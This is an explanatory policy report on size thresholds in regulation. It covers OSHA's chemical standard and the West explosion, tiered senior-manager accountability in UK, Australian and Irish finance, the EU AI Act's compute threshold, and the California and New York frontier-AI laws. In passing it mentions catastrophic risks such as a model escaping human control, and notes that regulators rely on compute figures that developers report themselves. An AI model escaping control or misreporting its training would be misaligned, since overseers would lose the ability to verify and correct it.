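Firms can also avoid OSHA's process safety standard by keeping less of a hazardous chemical on site. In a non-binding appendix to the standard, OSHA suggests that small employers order smaller shipments and keep their stock below the threshold. Because a smaller stock can release less gas, a cluster of sites just below the 1,500-pound threshold for chlorine might be a sign that the rule is working, whereas regulators usually treat bunching among banks as a distortion.

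The reduction may increase other risks, though. A plant that uses 30,000 pounds of chlorine a year could take 10 deliveries of 3,000 pounds or 25 deliveries of 1,200 pounds. The smaller deliveries would keep it below the threshold, but workers would have to connect and disconnect containers more often, and more trucks would carry chlorine through nearby towns. The plant would also no longer have to do the hazard analysis that might reveal these risks.

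OSHA's appendix also suggests storing hazardous material in separate parts of a site so that a release in one place cannot cause a release in another. Moving half of the material to a neighboring tank would not reduce the quantity counted toward the threshold, because the standard treats connected vessels, and separate vessels close enough to be involved in the same release, as a single process.

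### What a quantity threshold depends on

A threshold based on quantity requires somebody to have recognised the hazard before the accident. Even then, lawmakers may leave it out. Both US lists omitted ammonium nitrate, a well-known hazard that had killed more than 500 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and again in Texas City in 1947. The EU reduces this problem by setting limits for broad classes of hazard as well as for named substances. A highly toxic new chemical falls into one of these classes even if no lawmaker has heard of it, but someone must first test it.

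Regulators also need to agree on how much is dangerous. West held at most about 145 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, including 100 US tons in a railcar. That is less than an eighth of the EU's lower-tier threshold for fertiliser-grade material, so it would not by itself have brought the site under the Seveso directive. If the same material had failed the directive's detonation test, the site would have been in the upper tier. Canada requires an emergency plan for 22 US tons or more, and the West building alone held roughly two to three times that.

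An inspector can check quantity by weighing a delivery or measuring a tank, and more of a given chemical usually means a worse accident. It is less clear whether training compute could serve the same purpose for AI models. Even for chemicals, quantity doesn't account for how close people live to the site. Western Australia's code for storing more than 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate calls for a distance of 240 metres from homes. In West, Texas, an apartment complex stood about 140 metres from the centre of the blast. In October 2015, 83% of the 40 Texas sites that stored the fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

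Finally, regulators have to know which sites hold the material. OSHA said it could not target ammonium nitrate sites for inspection because it could not identify them. The data it received from the EPA's program covered only substances on the EPA's list. The Department of Homeland Security did collect reports on ammonium nitrate, but it had none from West. West had declared its stock in a 2012 report under a separate emergency planning law, but the local fire department had never held a drill at the site.

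## Personal accountability of executives, tiered by firm size

OSHA's chemical safety standard doesn't specify which manager is accountable for a failure. Some countries go further with financial firms, requiring each firm to name the executives in charge of its important areas and letting regulators penalise those executives as well as the firm.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and spread across the rest of the financial sector by 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, explained it in its guide *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2018). A senior manager, such as a chief executive, cannot start work until a regulator approves them. The firm must first confirm that the person is fit for the job, and must check again every year. It also sends the regulator a statement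 of responsibilities, a short document setting out what the person is accountable for, and updates it when the job changes significantly.

Senior managers also have a "duty of responsibility", under which the FCA can act against the manager in charge of the area where a firm breaks a rule. The FCA has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Suppose a broker's staff mislead customers for six months. A sales director who trained them, read the complaint figures and stepped in when complaints rose would have a good defence, but one who never looked at the figures would not.

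The regime also covers junior staff. Each year firms must certify employees whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone except support staff such as cleaners and receptionists.

Unlike the US rules on bank risk committees and chief risk officers, the regime does not itself make firms create new posts. A firm without a chair, for example, does not have to appoint one.

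### The three UK tiers

Banks and insurers answer to both the FCA and the PRA and have their own versions of the regime. The FCA sorts the firms it alone supervises, such as fund managers, brokers and consumer lenders, into three tiers.

The lightest tier, "limited scope", depends mainly on the type of business. It includes sole traders and companies whose only regulated business is a limited form of consumer credit, such as a dental practice that offers payment plans. "Core" is the default. The "enhanced" tier is for a small number of mostly large firms, and a firm enters it by meeting any one of these tests:

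| Test | Before 10 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Assets under management, three-year average | £50bn | £65bn |
| Annual revenue from regulated broking and advice, three-year average | £35m | £45m |
| Annual revenue from regulated consumer lending, three-year average | £100m | £130m |
| Regulated mortgages outstanding, for firms other than banks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Client money and assets | Counts as "large" under the FCA's client-asset rules | Same |
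| Investment firms | Counts as "significant", for example with total assets above £530m | Same |

Firms can also opt into a higher tier, and the FCA can move individual firms up, so the regime combines fixed thresholds with some case-by-case designation.

The next table draws on the FCA's *SYSC 23 Senior managers and certification regime*, and the number of roles comes from Skillcast's *SMCR solo-regulated firms FAQs*.

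| | Limited scope | Core | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of senior role that need approval | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Statement of responsibilities for each senior manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct rules for staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific responsibilities the firm must assign to senior managers | None | Up to 6 | Up to 13 |
| Named senior manager for every activity | No | No | Yes |
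| Map of who manages what | No | No | Yes |
| Handover material for new senior managers | No | No | Yes |

The FCA requires core firms to assign responsibilities such as preventing financial crime. Enhanced firms must also assign others, such as overseeing risk management and internal audit. Small banks must assign seven of these responsibilities, compared with 13 for other UK banks.

### Two firms in their tiers

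Linnet Furniture and Fulmar Brokers are invented. Linnet owns three shops and arranges loans for customers who want to pay for a sofa in instalments. It has permission for no other financial business, so it is a limited scope firm. It would typically need:

- FCA approval for one senior manager, here its managing director, with a statement of her responsibilities
- a yearly check that she is still fit for the role
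- training in the conduct rules for staff who arrange loans, and reports to the FCA when a breach leads to disciplinary action
- yearly certificates for any staff in roles that could do serious harm

If the shops mislead borrowers, the FCA can ask what the managing director did to prevent it.

Fulmar sells insurance to households and has been a core firm. Its regulated revenue is £40 million in 2026, £45 million in 2027 and £53 million in 2028, an average of £46 million. It meets the £45 million test when its 2028 figures fall due in early 2029, and the enhanced rules apply a year later. As a core firm, it already has approval for its chief executive, other executive directors, chair, and heads of compliance and anti-money-laundering. In early 2030 it must also:

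- get approval for people in the additional senior roles, such as a head of risk or internal audit, if it has them
- assign the extra responsibilities that apply to it
- name a senior manager for every activity, business area and function
- keep an up-to-date map of its management
- give each new senior manager the information they need to do the job

The FCA applies the tests to each company separately. If Fulmar's owners had split the business into two companies with average revenue of £23 million each, both would have stayed in the core tier.

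### Australia and Ireland

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime applies to banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. Under the Australian Government's *Financial Accountability Regime (Minister) Rules 2024* (2024), the list of accountable people is the same for a small bank as for a large one. It includes every board member and the senior executives in charge of areas such as finance, operations, risk, technology and compliance. Firms must register these people with the regulators and defer some of their pay.

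Size affects how much a firm must tell the regulators about them. Firms above the following levels of total assets have "enhanced notification" duties:

| Type of firm | Total assets above |
|---|---|
| Banks | A$20bn |
| General and life insurers | A$10bn |
| Private health insurers | A$3bn |
| Superannuation trustees, all funds together | A$30bn |

These firms must also submit accountability statements and maps, according to Investor Daily's *Government finalises minister rules to commence FAR regime*. The test uses a firm's latest annual figures, so a fast-growing firm crosses the threshold sooner than it would under the UK's three-year averages. Once one company in a group crosses its threshold, its related Australian companies in the regime are treated as having crossed too, so a large bank cannot keep a small sister insurer in the lighter category. However, the rule does not add together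 the assets of sister companies that are all below their thresholds.

In June 2026, Australia's two financial regulators announced plans to cut some of this paperwork by the end of the year. Firms would report only more significant changes in accountability, and their maps would no longer need to cover each executive's direct reports (Regulation Tomorrow, *ASIC and APRA announce FAR changes to reduce administrative burden*, 2026). The regulators said this would not lower accountability standards. In May, the prudential regulator, APRA (2026), was also finalising an increase in its own size threshold for treating a bank as significant, from A$20 billion to A$30 billion. The accountability threshold is set in the minister's rules, so it does not rise automatically with APRA's.

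Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime sorts firms mainly by type, covering banks, certain insurers and certain investment firms. It applied to executives from July 2024 and to non-executive directors a year later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Individual Accountability*. Firms in the regime need statements of responsibilities and a management map, and their senior people have a duty to take reasonable steps. Within firms, the central bank uses quantitative criteria to define the "material business lines" whose heads need its approval in advance, according to A&L Goodbody's *Individual Accountability Framework* (2023).

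### A minimum duty at every size

Unlike OSHA's standard, the UK and Australian accountability regimes require every firm within their scope, whatever its size, to have someone who is personally accountable for its conduct. Firms above a size threshold mostly need additional documents and approvals.

The UK's enhanced tier also requires every activity to have a named senior manager. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) notes that any responsibility a firm has not assigned falls to the chief executive by default, so the rule mainly makes it easier to establish who was in charge. That is valuable in a firm with dozens of managers but almost worthless at Linnet, where everybody knows who runs the shops.

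The duty also adjusts to the firm without a size threshold, because the test is what a person in that position could reasonably be expected to do. Linnet's managing director might meet it by reading complaints herself, while Fulmar's chief executive would need a reporting system and people to run it. This avoids a sudden jump in the duty at a particular size, but executives cannot look up which steps will be enough, and may respond by documenting far more than they need to.

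Personal accountability may matter most where a firm has little to lose, as at West Fertilizer. The owner of such a firm might not worry about a fine the firm could never pay, but would worry about a personal fine or a ban from the industry. These penalties can deter carelessness, though they cannot compensate the victims, since an individual can usually pay even less than the company.

The minimum has exceptions. A sole trader without employees does not need approval for the limited scope role, and the FCA's 2018 guide excluded payment firms from the regime. Only senior managers at UK banks and similar large investment firms, excluding credit unions, can face the harshest penalty, which is criminal liability for a decision that causes their institution to fail.

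### Evidence on conduct and cost

The official reviews rely mostly on opinion. The FCA reported that respondents to a 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that the UK regime was effective. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) likewise reported support for holding senior managers directly accountable, along with complaints about unnecessary cost. Financial firms and their trade bodies dominate such consultations. Because they would gain from lighter rules, their praise is some evidence in the regime's favour, but a firm can find clear responsibilities useful without treating its customers any better. Comparing misconduct at brokers just above and just below the revenue threshold would be a better test of what the enhanced tier adds.

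There is also little evidence on cost. In April 2026, ten years after the regime began, the FCA was still gathering evidence on what it costs firms to comply. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out the government's aim to halve the regime's burden, but without a reliable starting figure it will be hard to tell whether the government has succeeded.

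There have been few enforcement cases. In 2018 the UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. The small number could mean the regime deters misconduct, or that regulators find it hard to prove what a manager should have done. Both men worked at large banks, so we can learn little from their cases about how the duty works in a small firm.

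### The UK reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government announced a review of the regime in December 2022. The government and the regulators consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators published final rules for the first phase of changes in April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026)).

Most of the changes reduce paperwork. Firms now have up to six months to send in updated statements of responsibilities, and they need to send only the latest version. Some respondents expected only a modest saving, because firms must still keep a full record. Others worried that firms would miss deadlines and that documents would no longer match. The FCA also removed overlapping certification requirements, which it expected to cut the number of certified roles by about 15%.

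The change to temporary cover is more controversial. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm can appoint a stand-in without approval. The firm used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. The law firm Kennedys warned in *SM&CR reform* that unapproved people could hold critical roles for extended periods. The FCA decides almost all applications within three months, so a stand-in could serve for nearly six months. To limit the risk, the FCA applied the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins.

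A second phase depends on new legislation. The Treasury plans to take the certification rules out of statute, according to ACA Group's *FCA SM&CR Reforms Go Live*. In April the FCA expected to consult on its part of this phase later in the year.

The 30% rise in three of the enhanced-tier thresholds was meant to offset past inflation. According to AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and other alternative investment managers, the FCA estimated that about 110 firms would be above the original £50 billion threshold for fund managers when it planned it. A manager that averages £60 billion and meets none of the other tests can now move down to the core tier. It no longer needs a management map or formal handovers, but its chief executive still needs approval and a statement of responsibilities, and must take reasonable steps.

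The same three thresholds will now rise with consumer prices every five years. The FCA will round each increase up and will never lower a threshold. If inflation is 3% a year, the £65 billion threshold will become £76 billion in 2031.

Some respondents wanted the thresholds raised by 50% immediately, or updated every three years. Others wanted to replace the financial tests with measures of risk and complexity. The FCA kept the financial tests and a single price index because they are simple and clear, but it plans to review the thresholds again in the second phase.

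A few respondents proposed indexing the fund managers' threshold to asset prices instead of inflation. If markets rise by 7% a year, a manager with no new customers will grow by about 40% in five years, while 3% annual inflation will raise the threshold by only about 17% after rounding. The manager could enter the enhanced tier without taking on new business. But it would also be managing more of its customers' wealth, which is a reason to supervise it more closely. An asset-price index would also be as pro-cyclical as tying bank thresholds to the industry's assets.

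## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold with room for designation

The UK and Australian accountability regimes sort firms largely by size, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk", whatever the size of the company behind them. The company's size affects only how it may carry out some of those duties.

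Under the AI Act, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Unlike in banking, it does not depend on a firm failing.

### How a model comes under the stricter duties

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the test for systemic risk as it stood in July 2026. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has these capabilities. Benchmarks and other technical tests can also establish them. Separately, the Commission can designate a model if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

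Under *Article 52* (European Commission), a provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. Providers can know early because they plan large training runs and reserve computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble (text from Mishcon de Reya). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that a developer is usually certain it will meet the test one to three weeks before the main training run. If it commits on 1 March to a run that starts on 22 March, it has to notify by 15 March. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, came under stricter liquidity rules more than a year and a half after its assets passed the threshold. But a notice filed before training can include little about the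 model's dangers, because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend further submissions after training and again when the model is final.

In its notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, as it was on ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act. Since the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the argument should become easier to make as newer models surpass it.

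The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can also designate a model that the provider failed to notify it about. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, and the types of input and output. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, only if it has new reasons.

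As worded, the duty to notify also covers a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider has to judge whether they match without a number to check against. A method in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* could supply one by combining a model's results on varied benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability, which a regulator could compare across models.

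### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

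| Model | Estimated training compute | Against 10<sup>25</sup> | Against 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below (63%) | Below (6%) |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above (3.8 times) | Below (38%) |

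The first model would cross 10<sup>25</sup> if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice:

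16,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 6.05 million ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is very close to the estimate for the larger model in the table. Erben and colleagues want providers to report both figures, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Such checks matter because regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no government has an independent technical way to verify them.

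The Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, but developers can disagree about what to include. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the final model's parameters, with a few defined exceptions. Under that approach, if the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold. Compute used to answer questions after release does not count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes this as a serious gap.

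Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A draft of the guidelines presumed that a company took on the systemic-risk duties if its modification used more than a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Out-Law News reported that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, knew of no modification that large at the time. A business that used 10<sup>23</sup> operations to adapt a model to legal work would have been far below the threshold.

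### Whether to raise the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. No list appeared to be public in early December 2026, so there is no official count. The Commission describes the companies concerned as a "small number of providers", but one provider can have several models. Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted a threshold that only the 10 to 20 most advanced models would meet, which implies that more than 20 were already above 10<sup>25</sup>. The number has probably grown since.

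They recommended raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it twice a year. The 405-billion-parameter model in the table would no longer face the presumption. The Commission can make this change through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, whereas the Federal Reserve needs Congress to move some of its thresholds. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the Act has no formula for when or by how much. The July 2026 text still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

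Raising the threshold once, to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would solve the problem only briefly. Ansari cites a finding that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months. Erben and colleagues suggest that the Commission could instead set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

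This would be a form of indexing, with the same weakness as scoring developers by their share of a total. A dangerous model could drop below the threshold just because the leading companies had trained larger ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to give officials an early look at the most advanced models should rise with the frontier, while one meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability should fall as training methods improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first purpose better, since it compares models with the most advanced ones. A capability may also become less dangerous as defences improve, which is another reason to raise the threshold.

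Erben and colleagues add that the threshold does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. That is a good reason to tolerate some omissions, but the Commission would have to rely more on designation while fewer providers had a clear duty to notify it. Officials would have to find the dangerous models below 10<sup>26</sup> largely by themselves.

### Duties above the threshold

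The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

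None of these duties requires a risk committee or a chief risk officer. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company". The risk governance obligations come from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The EU also has no official technical standard for these models yet, so the most detailed duties bind only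 companies that have signed.

Signatories must write a safety framework that sets levels of risk based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards needed at each level. They must review the framework at least once a year after release. Before releasing a model, they must assess its risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

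A company must generally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining this judgement by the time it releases the model. It must usually update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health.

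### What the Code changes for smaller companies

The Code eases some duties for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. Under the EU's general definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and a small mid-cap fewer than 750, with limits on turnover or assets as well. Training compute is expensive, so few companies of this size cross the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) counted this link between compute and cost as an advantage. However, a start-up with 100 employees and little revenue can still cross the threshold if it raises enough money from investors.

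The clearest concessions are about who is responsible for risk. The Code presumes that a company has met this part if it follows the arrangements below, as appropriate to the risks its models pose.

| Responsibility | Larger companies | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or another independent body | One board member may have the main responsibility |
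| Managing the risks | Executives who run activities such as research or product development | Same |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Checking that it is adequate | A person or committee with support from internal audit, and from outside reviewers as appropriate | The board assesses it periodically |

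The third row could matter most. The sentence on smaller companies does not repeat the ban on also running research or product development, so a co-founder in charge of research might also monitor its risks. Similarly, the actuary of a small EU insurer may also be its risk manager, but the insurer, unlike the AI company, has an explicit duty to manage the conflict of interest. The Code's provision on giving risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments applies to every signatory, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

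Smaller companies may also include less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can ask the AI Office for help giving outside evaluators access to their models. According to the Code's preamble, they may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

The core work stays the same for a small developer. Heron AI, an invented start-up, has 120 employees and a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It can do without a risk committee and an internal audit department, but it still has to test the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and meet the incident deadlines. Its small size does not make it a less attractive target for outside attackers, and it must also plan to protect the model from attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million.

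The Code makes separate concessions for models that pose less risk, whoever makes them. If Heron's model were less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, the security commitment would not apply, since a thief would gain little. A company can also publish less and give outsiders less access if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The Code therefore reduces organisational demands and paperwork for small companies, but relaxes the safeguards themselves mainly for less dangerous models.

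The Digital Omnibus seems to have changed little here. The Commission proposed extending some of the Act's concessions for SMEs, such as simpler technical documentation, to small mid-caps, and expected this to help another 8,250 companies. But the Code had already been treating the two groups alike since July 2025. The consolidated text of Articles 51 and 52 shows no Omnibus amendments to the systemic-risk test.

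The division of responsibilities needs more explanation than the Code gives. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets this division in light of the principle of proportionality and practice in other safety-critical industries. It also offers providers a detailed checklist.

### Enforcement since August 2026

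The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office must therefore have at least a provisional view of which companies provide such models, even without a public list.

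In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By early December there seemed to be no public report of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, or of a provider rebutting the presumption. Companies may have notified models or argued their cases in private. Four months is also a short time to judge a power that depends on officials finding a model and building a case. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

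## California and New York: compute and revenue combined

Like the EU, California and New York start from training compute, but they reserve most duties for developers that also have high revenue.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

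The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| California rule | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
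|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let staff who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
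| Publish a risk framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give those staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic report contains almost nothing about the model's dangers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must state which languages its model supports, but not whether anyone tested its ability to help with biological weapons. If that developer concealed a serious incident, it would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so. Employees can sue a developer of any size for retaliation.

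### What the framework requires inside the company

A large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The ninth topic is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

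SB 53 lets each AI developer design those practices itself, but California can fine a developer that departs from them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, requires a large bank to have a risk committee and specifies how often it must meet and who may chair it. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to let a safety committee block a release must keep that promise, which is a much stricter obligation than if it had promised only a review by senior staff. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification.

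The law is more specific about the anonymous channel. The company must share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in a warning. The channel gives warnings a route to the board, as a chief risk officer does at a bank.

### How California arrived at $500 million

Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had no revenue test. Under the 2024 bill, covered models were those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and could not have released models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

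Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first had only the compute test. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report Newsom had commissioned after the veto, had concluded that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the committee therefore added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The AI company Anthropic had recently suggested that figure.

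The July amendments also deleted a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that finding was right, the revenue test would have exempted few companies at the time, but would exempt more as training became cheaper.

By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not explain why $500 million was chosen. The same changes dropped the audits that were to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

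The September version also created the lower tier, so that every frontier developer had some duties and better-resourced ones had stricter duties. Unlike the July version, it did not require a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue to publish a framework. It did require one with $20 million, which would have had no duties under the July version, to publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

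### New York's route to the same test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally based its threshold on spending. The version that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Developers had to value that compute at average published cloud prices, so a company could not stay under the threshold by using its own cheaper chips. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, expected the test to reach only a handful of leading laboratories.

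The bill also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier draft had no such minimum in its definition of a frontier model.

The bill placed its duties on large developers, so the distillation clause mainly affected companies that had already spent more than the required $100 million. A company that had trained a $150 million model and then distilled an $8 million version would have needed safeguards for both. The law firm Burgher Gray argued in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the clause would cover start-ups, such as a company with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation. But that company could not have spent $100 million.

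Under a different clause, even a small firm would have taken over a developer's duties if it bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model from that developer, however little the firm had spent on compute.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copy the two tiers and much of the wording of California's law.

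| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100m on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500m |
| Frontier developers below that line | No duties | Basic report and incident reports |
| Distilled models | Covered if compute cost over $5m | No separate rule |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
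| Responsibility inside the company | Named senior staff must ensure compliance | Company describes its own governance practices |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m for later violations | $1m, then $3m |

Besides the spending test, the amendment removed a developer's duty to name the people responsible for compliance, which resembled the UK's rules for senior managers in finance. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself, and the law does not specify whether a developer must count the compute that the larger model used to produce the training data.

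New York kept some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders should be able to see which developers accept that they count as large.

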